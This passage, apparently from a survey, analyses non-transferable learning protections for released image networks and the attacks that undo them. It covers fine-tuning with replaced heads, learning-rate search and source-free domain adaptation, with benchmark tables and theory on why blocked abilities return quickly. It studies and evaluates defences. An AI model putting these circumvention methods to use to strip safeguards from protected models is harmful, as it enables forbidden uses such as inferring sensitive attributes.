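Hong and colleagues built NTLBench, the benchmark in their survey, to run different NTL methods and attacks under the same conditions. It includes five methods, nine datasets, five network families and fifteen attacks. Five of the attacks use source data, four use labelled target data and six use unlabelled target data. More than 40,000 combinations are possible, but the attack results in the paper all come from CIFAR10 and STL10. The attacker gets 10% of the training set and can train for up to 50 epochs.

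Four kinds of plain fine-tuning using source data left the target accuracy of NTL, CUTI-domain and CUPI-domain within 0.3 points of where it was at release. H-NTL's target accuracy rose from 9.9% to at most 16.2%, and SOPHON's from 24.8% to at most 38.1%. The TransNTL attack brought NTL to 44.3% and the other four methods to between 60.1% and 63.7%, compared with 65.7% for an ordinary network. Hong and Liu worked on both papers, so these results extend the earlier one to more methods but are not an independent check of it.

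TransNTL helps an attacker misuse a network only if the source and target domains have the same labels, because it restores the ability that an ordinary network would have carried over from source to target. For example, a network trained on distorted photographs labelled with names does not learn to infer race.

### Target data, with and without labels

An attacker with labelled target data can fine-tune the network on the forbidden task. Deng et al. and Ding et al. both assume this attacker, and none of the five methods in NTLBench fully resisted the attack.

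If the target pictures have no labels, the attacker can use source-free domain adaptation, which adapts a trained network to a new domain without its original training data. Many such methods use the network to assign provisional labels to the new pictures, correct those labels by comparing similar pictures, and then train the network on the result. Wang and colleagues believed these methods would be ineffective against NTL. Hong and colleagues tested six of the methods and obtained the following target accuracies, in per cent.

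| Attack | NTL | CUTI-domain | H-NTL | SOPHON | CUPI-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9 | 10.7 | 9.9 | 24.8 | 11.3 |
| SHOT | 29.6 | 34.7 | 41.9 | 56.7 | 11.3 |
| CoWA | 12.4 | 12.7 | 10.1 | 26.1 | 11.3 |
| NRC | 19.8 | 35.5 | 12.1 | 55.6 | 12.2 |
| PLUE | 52.8 | 63.8 | 20.1 | 41.1 | 43.6 |
| AdaContrast | 9.8 | 10.0 | 12.1 | 33.4 | 11.3 |
| DIFO | 9.2 | 9.2 | 42.1 | 51.3 | 10.4 |

For every protection, at least one attack brought target accuracy above 40%. PLUE brought CUTI-domain within two points of the ordinary network's 65.7%. But no attack worked well on all five protections, and an attacker with no labels cannot tell which one has worked. The best figure in each column therefore overstates what such an attacker could count on. Fifty labelled pictures would be enough to tell 10% accuracy from 50%, and so to choose an attack that worked, though they are far too few to train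 a good classifier from scratch.

These results also show why source accuracy should not count when judging an attack. AdaContrast lowered CUTI-domain's source accuracy to 9.3% without improving target accuracy. PLUE left source accuracy at 76.1% and raised target accuracy to 63.8%. NTLBench's combined score, the average of source accuracy and target error, is about 50 after AdaContrast and 56 after PLUE. The lower score makes AdaContrast appear to damage the protection more, even though it did not help the attacker use the model on the target. Hong and colleagues avoid this problem by ranking the attacks in this experiment by target accuracy alone.

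### Without the weights, or without data

An attacker without the weights cannot fine-tune the network, but Xiang and colleagues showed that altering the input images can still restore much of its accuracy on the target domain.

The opposite case is an attacker who has the network but no data. *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher* (2025) studies how to train a new network to imitate a protected one using only synthetic pictures. NTL disrupts the usual procedure because the synthetic pictures drift from the source domain into regions where the protected network fails. The paper proposes a correction and acknowledges that the correction could undermine NTL's protection of intellectual property.

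### How realistic is labelled target data?

Hong and colleagues call access to labelled target data "a strong assumption" that may not always hold in practice. Whether an attacker has such data depends mainly on the forbidden use.

If the forbidden task has different labels from the original one, the attacker needs labelled examples even when the model has no protection. For example, a face-recognition network outputs names, so an attacker must train it on faces labelled by race before it can output race. A defence that assumes the attacker has no such labels therefore stops only attackers whom an ordinary network would also stop.

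An attacker can do without labels if the source and target domains share the same ones, but labelling may be quick anyway. It takes about 67 minutes to label 800 everyday pictures at five seconds each, though it takes about 67 hours to label 800 medical scans if a specialist needs five minutes for each. Target-specified NTL usually requires labelled target pictures, and Deng and colleagues assume that the owner can collect samples of the restricted domain. If the owner can collect and label them, a determined attacker often can too.

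The assumption that an attacker has no labels is most plausible for commercial protection. A customer might want to use a licensed model at a second site without paying for a second licence, and labelling pictures from that site could cost more than the licence. Protection is also most useful in this case, at least in principle, because a customer with no labels cannot train a model from scratch instead.

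A defence that makes this assumption depends partly on labels being expensive. That can change when someone publishes a suitable dataset, and the owner cannot then recall weights that people have already downloaded.

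## How much performance fine-tuning restores, and with how many samples

Deng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an NTL network on its target domain with tens of thousands of labelled images, and the protection failed almost completely. The paper also claims that a few samples are enough to undo NTL, but this experiment doesn't show how few are needed.

### Twenty epochs on CIFAR-10

The network was CAFormer, an image classifier with 53.9 million weights, pre-trained on ImageNette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes. Deng and colleagues applied NTL with CIFAR-10 as the target domain, which left ImageNette accuracy at 90.2%, compared with 99.6% for the unprotected network. They then fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs of 250 updates, with 200 images per batch and a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, and repeated each run five times. The table gives average CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) at four points during fine-tuning.

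| Network and strategy | 1 epoch | 5 epochs | 10 epochs | 20 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 49.1 | 59.5 | 60.6 | 62.7 |
| Unprotected, released head, all weights trained | 42.8 | 78.5 | 82.4 | 84.8 |
| NTL, released head, all weights trained | 11.7 | 72.5 | 81.4 | 84.4 |
| Unprotected, new head, all weights trained | 43.1 | 79.1 | 83.4 | 85.1 |
| NTL, new head, all weights trained | 38.1 | 78.5 | 84.1 | 86.7 |
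| Unprotected, new head, rest frozen | 13.5 | 28.5 | 37.3 | 44.5 |
| NTL, new head, rest frozen | 19.7 | 42.6 | 50.9 | 56.2 |

When the attacker started from the released head and trained all weights, they got (84.4 − 62.7)/(84.8 − 62.7) = 98% of the advantage that pre-training gives. With a new head, the NTL network did slightly better than the unprotected one.

NTL delayed the recovery of accuracy. After one epoch with the released head, accuracy was 11.7%, barely above the 10.3% at release, and an attacker who stopped there might have concluded that the protection worked. After five epochs it was 72.5%, or 68% of the advantage available at that point. Replacing the head removed most of the delay. The NTL network then reached 38.1% after one epoch and 78.5% after five, which is 97% of the advantage. Replacing the head takes the attacker no extra effort, so the real delay is closer to the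 figures with a new head.

After the first epoch, training from scratch was ahead of every released network, including the unprotected one. At this learning rate, someone limited to 250 updates would have gained nothing from the pre-trained weights, with or without NTL.

With the feature extractor frozen, the NTL network beat the unprotected one at every point in the table, probably because NTL training had already trained its extractor on CIFAR-10 images. This attack is still not worth making, since its 56.2% accuracy is below what training from scratch achieves.

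The two datasets also have different labels, such as golf balls and parachutes in ImageNette and animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so even the unprotected network scored only 9.3% on CIFAR-10 before fine-tuning. This left no visible ability for NTL to remove. The experiment measures whether NTL makes a new task harder to learn, and NTL made little difference after a few epochs. Fine-tuning doesn't overcome every protection method, since a network protected with SOPHON, Deng and colleagues' own method, stayed below 16% under the same three strategies.

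The number of images the attacker had is uncertain by a factor of two. Deng and colleagues say they split each restricted dataset's training set in half between defender and attacker. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so the attacker would have had 25,000. But each epoch had 250 updates with batches of 200, which uses 50,000 images. Their test of other batch sizes also implies 50,000 per epoch (20,000 updates over 20 epochs at a batch size of 50, and 4,000 updates at 250). Either the attacker had the full training set, including the images used for NTL training, or one "epoch" was two passes through half of it. The attacker therefore had 2,500 or 5,000 labelled images per class, which is more than "a few".

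The baselines for other target datasets suggest that pre-training helps at least as much when labels are scarcer. STL-10 has only 5,000 training images, or 250 per class if the set is halved. On this dataset, training from scratch reached 46.3%, and fine-tuning the unprotected network reached 71.7%. On CINIC-10, which extends CIFAR-10 with shrunken ImageNet images and has 90,000 training images, the figures were 51.3% and 74.4%. Deng and colleagues do not report results for an NTL network on either dataset.

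### The area between two learning curves

Repeating an attack with different amounts of data shows how much it needs, and SLC-AUC, the signed area that Ding and colleagues use, condenses the results into one number. Let A_ft(n) be the accuracy of the released network after fine-tuning on n target images, and A_sc(n) the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on the same images. Then

SLC-AUC = ∫ [A_ft(n) − A_sc(n)] d(log n).

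Suppose fine-tuning gives accuracies of 0.60, 0.80 and 0.90 with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images, and training from scratch gives 0.20, 0.60 and 0.90. The gaps are 0.40, 0.20 and 0. If the points are joined with straight lines and the number of images is plotted on a base-10 logarithmic scale, the area between the two curves is (0.40 + 0.20)/2 + (0.20 + 0)/2 = 0.40. With natural logarithms the area is 0.92, because each factor of ten is then 2.3 units wide instead of 1.

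Ding and colleagues define the measure as an area on a plot and do not give a formula, so the base of the logarithm has to be inferred. Their highest score is 2.12. In base 10, this would require an implausibly large lead over more than a hundredfold range of image counts, so they probably used natural logarithms. If so, 2.12 would correspond to an average lead of 46 percentage points between 73 and 7,300 images.

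The table summarizes SLC-AUC scores for twenty ordered pairs of digit datasets, all using VGG-11, an older and simpler image network. Every attack fine-tuned all the weights for 30 epochs. For each target, the table gives the range of scores across its four possible sources.

| Target domain | NTL | CUTI-domain |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.35 to 0.47 | 0.70 to 1.07 |
| USPS | 0.16 to 0.83 | 1.86 to 2.12 |
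| MNIST-M | 1.19 to 1.37 | 1.15 to 1.49 |
| SVHN | 1.45 to 1.49 | 0.68 to 1.53 |
| SYN-D | 1.52 to 1.64 | 0.98 to 1.67 |

All forty scores are positive, averaging 1.04 for NTL and 1.27 for CUTI-domain, so on every pair the attacker did better overall with the protected network than with random weights. With Ding and colleagues' own pruning method, most of the scores were negative. The comparison doesn't include an unprotected VGG-11, so a score of 1.04 could mean that NTL removed half of the benefit of pre-training or none of it.

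For most targets, the NTL scores hardly depend on the source. For example, networks protected on MNIST and SVHN scored equally well on the synthetic digits of SYN-D, though SVHN resembles them much more closely. This suggests that the attacker is not only recovering what carried over from the source.

### About seven hundred digits

Ding and colleagues also report accuracies for a small attack, with MNIST as the source and 10% of USPS as the target data. The standard USPS training set has 7,291 images, so the attacker had about 729, or 73 per digit. If these runs used the paper's defaults of 30 epochs and batches of 256, each took about 90 updates. The table gives target accuracy (%) for three learning rates.

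| Protection and weights trained | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTL, all weights | 79 | 73 | 60 |
| CUTI-domain, all weights | 56 | 95 | 96 |
| NTL, final layers only | 79 | 69 | 26 |
| CUTI-domain, final layers only | 18 | 73 | 7 |

An attacker can quickly try all of these settings and keep the best one, so the figures that matter are 79% for NTL and 96% for CUTI-domain. The 96% came from the smallest learning rate. These runs used Adam, an update rule that usually moves each weight by no more than about the learning rate per step, so 90 updates at 10⁻⁵ would have moved a typical weight by less than about 0.001.

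This is the best evidence so far that a small amount of target data can undo a protection, but the table has no from-scratch baseline, and USPS is so easy that a new network might also do well with 729 images. The figures are also hard to reconcile with the SLC-AUC scores. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, the default for those scores, NTL was 23 points ahead of CUTI-domain in the table, yet its SLC-AUC on this pair was only 0.23, compared with 2.03 for CUTI-domain. Both scores subtract the same from-scratch curve, so either CUTI-domain was far ahead at other sample sizes, or the two sets of runs differed in a way the paper does not explain.

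CUTI-domain's features probably contain a fair amount of information about the target digits, despite its low scores of 18% and 7% when only the final layers were trained. *Probe-Me-Not* (2024), a paper on protecting feature extractors, provides evidence for this. It froze the convolutional part of VGG-11 and trained a new head on 10% of the target data, using a learning rate that adjusted automatically, until accuracy stopped improving. The table shows five of the nine pairs tested, in per cent.

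| Source and target | Labelled images | Unprotected | NTL | CUTI-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS | about 729 | 96.4 | 78.1 | 93.6 |
| SYN-D to MNIST | 6,000 | 97.1 | 90.6 | 96.0 |
| SVHN to MNIST-M | about 6,000 | 71.5 | 72.6 | 61.5 |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | about 6,000 | 68.2 | 33.7 | 56.1 |
| USPS to MNIST-M | about 6,000 | 65.2 | 12.8 | 33.7 |

CUTI-domain reached 93.6% accuracy from MNIST to USPS with frozen features, so the 7% and 18% probably came from badly chosen learning rates. Over all nine pairs, this attacker's accuracy averaged 82.7% with the unprotected network, 74.1% with CUTI-domain and 59.8% with NTL.

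NTL did better, and with USPS as the source it held accuracy to 12.8% on MNIST-M and 28.2% on SYN-D when the feature extractor was frozen. But an attacker who has the weights can fine-tune the feature extractor too. When Ding and colleagues fine-tuned every weight, NTL's SLC-AUC from USPS to MNIST-M was 1.32, about the same as for the other sources. Poor accuracy with frozen features is therefore weak evidence of how the network will respond to full fine-tuning.

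### Photographs in NTLBench

Hong and colleagues tested the same kind of attack on photographs in NTLBench, with CIFAR-10 and STL-10 as source and target. They split each dataset 8:1:1 into training, validation and test data and gave the attacker 10% of the training part. If they split only the public training sets, the attacker had 4,000 labelled images (400 per class) when the target was CIFAR-10 and 400 (40 per class) when it was STL-10. If they included the public test sets, the totals were 4,800 and 1,040. The results are averages over domain pairs, so they combine attacks that used a few hundred images with attacks that used several thousand.

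With 32 images per batch, the 50-epoch limit would allow 650 updates when training on 400 images and 6,250 when training on 4,000. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

| Strategy | NTL | CUTI-domain | H-NTL | CUPI-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.9 | 10.7 | 9.9 | 11.3 |
| Released head, all weights trained | 17.6 | 8.8 | 53.3 | 58.4 |
| New head, all weights trained | 37.8 | 15.9 | 10.4 | 53.1 |
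| Released head, rest frozen | 10.2 | 10.6 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| New head, rest frozen | 9.6 | 9.7 | 9.7 | 12.1 |

These protections look much stronger than in the other experiments. The best attack on NTL reached 37.8%, and the best on CUTI-domain only 15.9%. H-NTL and CUPI-domain recovered more, to 53.3% and 58.4%, but both stayed below the 65.7% that an ordinary network scores on the target without fine-tuning.

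There is good reason to doubt that the networks were so resistant. When the attacker kept CUTI-domain's released head and trained every weight, target accuracy ended at 8.8% and source accuracy fell from 85.1% to 10.1%. Such low accuracy on both domains looks more like a failed training run than a successful defence, and too high a learning rate can cause it. Hong and colleagues tried several settings for each defence and kept the best, but they describe no similar search for the attacks.

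On the same data, PLUE beat all four strategies on NTL and CUTI-domain, and TransNTL beat them on H-NTL and CUPI-domain, though neither attack uses target labels. An attacker with labelled target pictures can ignore the labels and run PLUE, so CUTI-domain's protection is weaker than the 15.9% suggests. That figure covers only the four strategies.

It is also unclear whether some of these attacks succeeded, because the results include neither a network trained from scratch nor an unprotected network fine-tuned on the same images. Even the rise from 9.9% to 37.8% may not mean that starting from the NTL network helped the attacker. Deng and colleagues' network reached 46.3% on STL-10 from random weights, though with a different architecture and at least 2,500 images. A VGG-13 trained from scratch on Hong and colleagues' smaller sets might have scored near 37.8% too.

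### Why the results differ so much

Fine-tuning an NTL network gave 84% to 87% in one study, 79% in another and 38% in a third. No study varied all the relevant conditions one at a time, so it is only partly clear which matter most.

The learning rate clearly affects how much accuracy fine-tuning restores. With CUTI-domain on USPS, changing only the learning rate, from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵, raised accuracy from 56% to 96%. For NTL, accuracy was higher at 10⁻³ (79%) than at 10⁻⁵ (60%). No single learning rate therefore tests both protections fairly, and an experiment that fixes one in advance is likely to make some defence look stronger than it is.

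The choice of strategy can matter as much. In NTLBench, replacing the head raised the result for NTL from 17.6% to 37.8% and lowered the result for H-NTL from 53.3% to 10.4%. An attacker who tried only one strategy would have thought one of the two networks was safe.

Architecture probably explains some of the rest. CAFormer is a large modern network, while the VGG-13 in NTLBench is an older design. Hong and colleagues used VGG-13 without batch normalisation, a step that keeps the signals inside a network at a steady scale and makes it easier to train. A network without this step may get stuck more easily when training starts from bad weights, but it may also take longer to train from scratch. Architecture could therefore affect the attacker's baseline as much as it affects the attack.

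In VGG networks, which end in several fully connected layers, the amount of performance restored also depends on where the head begins. Hong and colleagues retrained only the last of these layers, and accuracy stayed between 9.6% and 12.1% for all four protections. *Probe-Me-Not* retrained all of them, freezing only the convolutional layers, and restored most of the target performance. Both results would make sense if the damage is mainly in the fully connected layers, because the last layer would then receive spoiled features while the convolutional layers still produced good ones. None of these papers tests this directly.

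Shared labels may both hinder and help the attacker. With CIFAR-10 and STL-10, NTL trains the network to misclassify target pictures using the same labels the attacker wants, so the released head may be a bad place to start. But an ordinary network can already classify most of the target pictures, and an attack may be able to recover that ability. With ImageNette and CIFAR-10, the attacker has to teach the network new labels in any case, so there is no earlier ability to recover, and the attacker benefits from whatever general features the network still has.

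Deng and colleagues' attacker also had at least six times as many CIFAR-10 images as the one in NTLBench, if Hong and colleagues split only the public training set. The extra data probably explains part of the gap between 84% and 38%, but it can't explain all of it, because CUTI-domain reached 96% with 729 digits and 15.9% with a similar or larger number of photographs. Digits are much easier to classify than photographs, and a small sample covers more of their variety.

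### How few is a few?

In research on learning from small samples, "a few" usually means one to ten labelled examples per class. The attacks on NTL use far more. The smallest attack with a separately reported accuracy used about 73 images per class, on USPS. NTLBench may have used as few as 40 per class on STL-10, but it averages that result with the result of a larger attack. Ding and colleagues' learning curves also cover other sample sizes, but SLC-AUC combines those results into one number.

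The closest test with very small samples is of a method related to NTL. *Self-Destructing Models* (Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022) tried to train BERT-tiny, a very small language model, to recognise a person's profession but not their gender from short professional biographies. One protection it tested was adversarial censoring, in which an extra layer learns to predict gender from the model's features while training changes the features to make that prediction fail. Like NTL, censoring acts on the model as released and takes no account of fine-tuning.

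With the original biographies, a model with random weights learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from only ten examples, presumably by looking at pronouns. Pre-training could hardly improve on that, and no protection could make things worse for the attacker. All pronouns were therefore replaced with "they" and "their" to make the forbidden task hard enough to test the protection. Whether ten examples are enough evidently depends on the task at least as much as on the protection.

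Their measure of the attacker's gain from n examples is

gain(n) = max over f of M(f(θ, Dₙ)) − max over f of M(f(θᵣ, Dₙ)),

where θ is the released model, θᵣ is a model with random weights, Dₙ is a training set of n examples, f is a way of fine-tuning and M is the resulting performance. Averaging the gain over several values of n gives something close to SLC-AUC. The main difference is that the attacker chooses the best way of fine-tuning separately for each model. Henderson and colleagues tried 50 combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of steps and frozen layers in each search, and repeated the search with six random seeds and subsets of the data. The CUTI-domain results on USPS show why this matters, since an attacker who had stayed with the default learning rate would have missed 40 points of accuracy.

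Censoring appeared to have no effect after fine-tuning. The censored model learned to identify gender about as well as an ordinary one, even from small training sets, whereas a model that Henderson and colleagues had trained against simulated fine-tuning did little better than random weights. The search gave the attacker an advantage by scoring each setting on the full evaluation set, which a real attacker with few labels could not do. The experiment also used a tiny model on a binary text classification task. The result makes it plausible that a protection like NTL would fail with a few examples, but an image classifier with ten classes may behave differently.

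Taken literally, Deng and colleagues' claim about "only a few samples" goes beyond their evidence. It holds up reasonably well if it means several hundred labelled images and an easy task like reading digits. For photographs, the near-complete recovery of an NTL network took at least 2,500 images per class, and attacks with 40 to 400 per class gave mixed results that better training would probably improve. Very small samples also limit networks without NTL. Seven images per class brought Motiian and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network to only 39.1% on street numbers, and an attacker can hardly expect a protected network to do much better. Ding and colleagues' statement that target performance may survive NTL given "sufficient training data and carefully selected hyperparameters" fits the results more closely.

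The difference matters less to an owner than it might seem, because one person can label even 25,000 photographs, at five seconds each, in about 35 hours of work.

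## Why the lost ability comes back so quickly

The usual explanation for the failure of NTL has four parts. A network can do badly on the target domain because its head attaches wrong labels to features that still separate the classes, which is easy to repair. NTL's distance term moves the target domain away from the source without mixing the target classes. The feature extractor therefore usually keeps class information that a new head can use. Because the loss is steep where the network is confidently wrong, fine-tuning starts to correct the error at once. Some of these claims have better evidence than others. A theoretical result from 2026 shows that a network can recover in a single update even if its features contain no information about the label.

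### Wrong labels and blurred features

Ding and colleagues write that a high target loss can result "from either incorrect class mapping or indistinct features". With incorrect class mapping, cats and dogs still produce different feature vectors, but the head assigns them the wrong labels. If the features are indistinct, the vectors for cats and dogs are nearly the same, and no head can separate them.

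The earlier network, which answers every digit with the next one up, scores 0%. An attacker who suspects some fixed swap of labels can show it one labelled picture of each digit, write down the ten answers, and use them as a translation table. This raises accuracy to 100% with ten examples and no training. The attacker can also make the same repair inside the network. The head has one row of weights per label, and putting the rows in the right order corrects every answer.

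A real network would follow such a rule less reliably. If it gives the swapped label for 90% of pictures, a table built from one example per class is fully correct only 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Using the most common answer among five examples per class raises that to at least 92%. The extra examples only average out noise, because the network can already tell the digits apart.

Gradient descent can make this kind of repair even if no one notices the pattern. Suppose a classifier has one feature h, which is +1 for class A and −1 for class B, and one weight w. It gives class A the probability 1/(1 + exp(−wh)), so it classifies every example correctly if w is positive and incorrectly if w is negative. For both classes, the probability of the correct label is p = 1/(1 + exp(−w)), and with a step size of 1, each update adds 1 − p to w. The table starts from w = −4.

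| Updates | Weight | Probability of the correct label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4.00 | 0.02 | 0% |
| 1 | −3.02 | 0.05 | 0% |
| 2 | −2.06 | 0.11 | 0% |
| 3 | −1.18 | 0.24 | 0% |
| 4 | −0.41 | 0.40 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 100% |

One labelled example of either class is enough, because both classes depend on the same weight. Accuracy stays at zero for four updates while the loss falls steadily. Something similar may have happened in the CIFAR-10 experiment by Deng and colleagues, where the accuracy of an NTL network with its released head was near chance after one epoch and above 70% after five.

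If h were +1 for both classes, no weight on h could give more than 50% accuracy, and the attacker would have to retrain the part of the network that produces h. We cannot tell from a network's accuracy at release which kind of failure it has. Three idealised ten-class networks illustrate this.

| Released network | Target accuracy at release | With the best new head |
|---|---|---|
| Every label shifted by one, features separate the classes | 0% | 100% |
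| One label for every picture, features separate the classes | 10% | 100% |
| One label for every picture, identical features | 10% | 10% |

Evidence from ordinary networks also suggests that separated classes are easy to relearn. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020) compares ImageNet networks trained with different losses. A new classifier relearning the ImageNet classes from limited data did better on networks whose features kept those classes further apart. On most other datasets, the same networks did worse. An attacker therefore benefits from separation between the target classes, and separation between the source classes is no substitute.

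### Moving a domain without mixing its classes

MMD, the distance term in the NTL loss, does not use the labels. In the earlier numerical example, the source features were at 0 and 0.5, the target features were at 2 and 2.5, and MMD was 1.71. Suppose the lower value in each pair belongs to class A and the higher one to class B, and the head predicts A below 0.25 and B above. The head classifies every source picture correctly but predicts B for every target picture, so target accuracy is 50%. An attacker can raise that to 100% by changing one number, the threshold, from 0.25 to 2.25.

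The same holds in many dimensions. Suppose NTL adds one fixed vector v to the features of every target picture. The head's score for label k then changes from w_k·z + b_k to w_k·z + b_k + w_k·v. The added term is the same for every target picture, so an attacker can cancel it by adjusting the constant b_k. With ten labels, that means adjusting ten numbers. The shift leaves the distances between target features unchanged, yet it can by itself bring the similarity between the domains close to zero, which is most of what it takes to get a high MMD.

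MMD also increases when the target features move closer together, but only a little. Moving them from 2 and 2.5 to 2.2 and 2.3 raises MMD from 1.71 to 1.83, and a threshold of 2.25 still separates the classes perfectly.

Real networks tend to give the whole target domain one label, as the threshold example would predict. According to *When Data-Free Knowledge Distillation Meets Non-Transferable Teacher*, NTL maps target data to a cluster far from the source, and the network often assigns the whole cluster to a single class. The class can vary from run to run, and the owner can choose it by adding a term to the loss. When Wang and colleagues used MNIST as the source and USPS as the target, accuracy on USPS stayed near 14% whichever scaling factor they changed. This would make sense if the network gave nearly every USPS digit the same label, and that label was correct for about 14% of the test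 set.

The NTL loss allows the network to give the same answer for every target picture. With ten equally common classes, that answer is right for one picture in ten, but the average target loss can still reach 10 if the network is confident enough in its wrong answers on the other nine (0.9 × 11.1 = 10). An owner who wants blurred features therefore has to add a term to the loss that blurs them.

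Ding and colleagues do this with a term based on Fisher discriminant analysis, a classical measure of how well groups separate:

R = γ · (sum of distances from each class average to the overall average) / (sum of distances from each example to its own class average).

Suppose four target features lie at 0, 1, 9 and 10. If 0 and 1 belong to class A and 9 and 10 to class B, the ratio R is 9/2 = 4.5. If A has 0 and 9 and B has 1 and 10, R is 1/18, or about 0.06. Minimising R pushes the class averages together and spreads out the members of each class. In two-dimensional plots of features from MNIST and USPS, the target classes are blurred with this term and form clearer clusters without it, while the source classes stay apart.

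Ding and colleagues also prove that, for two classes of equal size, some network minimises R and makes the classes indistinguishable, but not every minimiser does so. If class A has features at −1 and +1 and class B at −3 and +3, both averages are zero and so is R, yet the rule "A if the feature is between −2 and +2" classifies every example correctly. A linear head would reach only 75% accuracy on these features, so a linear probe would understate what an attacker can do with a slightly larger head.

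Their results suggest that blurring the target classes helps protect a network. They applied the full method, which also removes many of the network's weights, to several networks that had learned from unlabelled pictures. Two of these still had visible target clusters afterwards, and the method protected such networks less well than one trained with labels, whose target classes had blurred. But the comparison does not separate the effect of blurring from that of removing weights.

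### What frozen features show

Linear probes, which train a new linear head on a network's frozen features, can test whether class information survives NTL. In Deng and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-10, the probe reached 56.2% accuracy on the NTL network, higher than on the unprotected one. The released NTL model had performed at chance, so its features contained far more class information than its outputs did.

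But NTL itself may have put some of that information there, because it trained on labelled CIFAR-10 pictures. To lower the probability of "cat" only on pictures of cats, a network has to distinguish cats from other animals. Training on wrong answers can therefore teach the classes too, although a network that gives every picture the same answer doesn't need to learn them. Simply training on many CIFAR-10 pictures could also have adapted the early layers to small, blurry images.

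An attacker benefits from these features wherever they came from, but the explanation for the quick recovery depends on whether NTL fails to remove an ability or adds one. Testing a method that uses no target labels would separate these two possibilities more cleanly. Zeng and Lu brought target accuracy close to chance with such a method, so any class information in its target features could not have come from labels supplied during protection.

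NTL usually leaves usable class information in the features, but the results on digits indicate that it can also remove this information. In the *Probe-Me-Not* experiments, new heads did much worse on NTL features than on unprotected ones, even though NTL had the advantage of training on target data. With USPS as the source and MNIST-M as the target, accuracy stayed close to chance.

Hong and colleagues report the strongest counter-evidence. On photographs, retraining only the last layer of an NTL network left target accuracy at about 10%. Fine-tuning the released last layer on target data cut source accuracy from 83.9% to 64.2%, so the training clearly did change the layer. A badly tuned attack might still explain the low target accuracy, but it seems more likely that the vectors reaching the last layer no longer separated the target classes in a way that a single layer could use.

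Damage inside the head would reconcile this with the results on digits. ReLU units could cause such damage, though this is a conjecture. They output zero for any negative input, and the first two of the three layers in Wang and colleagues' head use them. If a unit's input is −3 for one target class and −5 for another, its output is 0 for both. If every unit in a layer has negative inputs for all target pictures, the last layer receives the same vector for each picture, even though the outputs of the convolutional layers still differ between classes.

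### The gradient of a confident mistake

Suppose a ten-class network shown a picture of a cat gives "dog" a probability of 0.99 and "cat" 0.001. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to each class's score is the predicted probability minus the true one, which is +0.99 for "dog" and −0.999 for "cat". A gradient step of size 1 on the scores therefore lowers "dog" and raises "cat" by about one unit each. If "dog" starts five units above each of the other nine classes, three such steps give "cat" the highest score.

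This explains why an attacker can recover from a confident error, but a wrong start is still no better than a neutral one. A network that gives all ten labels a probability of 0.1 has a slope of −0.9 for the correct label, nearly as steep as −0.999, and has much less to undo. In the one-weight classifier, a start at w = 0 needs one update, −4 needs five and −40 needs 41, because no update can move the weight by more than 1. Confident mistakes therefore delay recovery, which fits the CIFAR-10 experiment, where replacing the head removed most of the delay.

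The NTL loss caps the target error, but the attacker's loss has no cap, so this slope remains. Deng and colleagues argue that the slope also makes the owner's training easily diverge when it maximises cross-entropy, because the slope does not shrink as the error grows.

A steep slope at the output is not enough for fast learning, because training changes weights and not scores. The gradient for the weights is

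∇L = Jᵀ(p − y),

where p − y is the list of slopes for the scores and J, the Jacobian, records how much each score changes when each weight rises slightly. If a layer's ReLU units all output zero for target pictures, the entries of J for the weights below them are zero, and even a large error leaves those weights unchanged. Some of the networks that Hong and colleagues could not restore may have been in this state. How fast a network recovers thus depends on J as well as on what its features contain.

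### Recovery from zero information

Even blurring the target features completely would not guarantee a slow recovery, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*. They consider features Z with zero mutual information about the target label Y, written I(Y; Z) = 0. Such features have the same distribution for every label, so no head of any size can do better than guess from how common each label is. For ten equally common labels, its cross-entropy cannot go below 2.30. A network can fail a linear probe while its features still carry a lot of information about the label.

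Their counterexample has one weight, a. The input X is +1 or −1, the correct label Y equals X, and the network computes Z = aX. The owner releases it with a = 0, so Z is always 0 and reveals nothing about the label. The squared-error loss is

L(a) = ½(aX − X)² = ½(a − 1)²,

because X² = 1. At release the loss is 0.5 and the slope is a − 1 = −1. One step of size 1 moves the weight to 0 − 1 × (−1) = 1. The network now computes Z = X, its loss is zero, and every answer is correct.

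A single labelled example is enough to restore the ability, since an example with X = +1 also determines the answer for X = −1. The result doesn't depend much on the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the loss falls below 0.01 after 19 updates.

The recovery is possible because the input still contains the label information, and a single multiplication can extract it. The Jacobian in this example is X for every value of a, including a = 0, and X completely determines the label. Rosati and colleagues extend this to any layer that computes Wφ(x) + b from fixed features φ(x). Setting W to zero removes all information from the layer's output but leaves its Jacobian unchanged.

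For two of the protections in Hong and colleagues' benchmark, H-NTL and CUPI-domain, retraining only the last layer barely raised target accuracy, but training all the weights raised it above 50%. A new last layer can only use the vectors it receives from the earlier layers, whereas full fine-tuning can change them.

A model whose output contains no information about the label can also fail to recover at all. Suppose a network computes Z = abX, where a and b are its weights. The output is always zero at both (a, b) = (0, 1) and (0, 0), so it contains no information about the label in either case. From (0, 1), one gradient step of size 1 leads to (1, 1), which is perfect. At (0, 0), however, the slope for each weight is proportional to the other weight, so both slopes are zero and gradient descent never moves. The model at (0, 0) is still fragile, because an attacker can edit the weights directly.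 Setting both to 0.01 and then training with a step size of 1 brings ab to 0.96 in seven updates.

Conversely, information can remain in the weights without speeding up recovery. In another example from Rosati and colleagues, a one-weight model learns from a harmful example with label +1 or −1 and then from harmless examples with label 0. With a step size of 0.1 and 20 harmless updates, the weight ends at +0.012 or −0.012, so its sign still identifies the harmful label exactly. Yet fine-tuning at the same step size takes 19 updates to bring the loss to 0.01, the same number as when starting from a weight of 0.

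### Same outputs, different speeds

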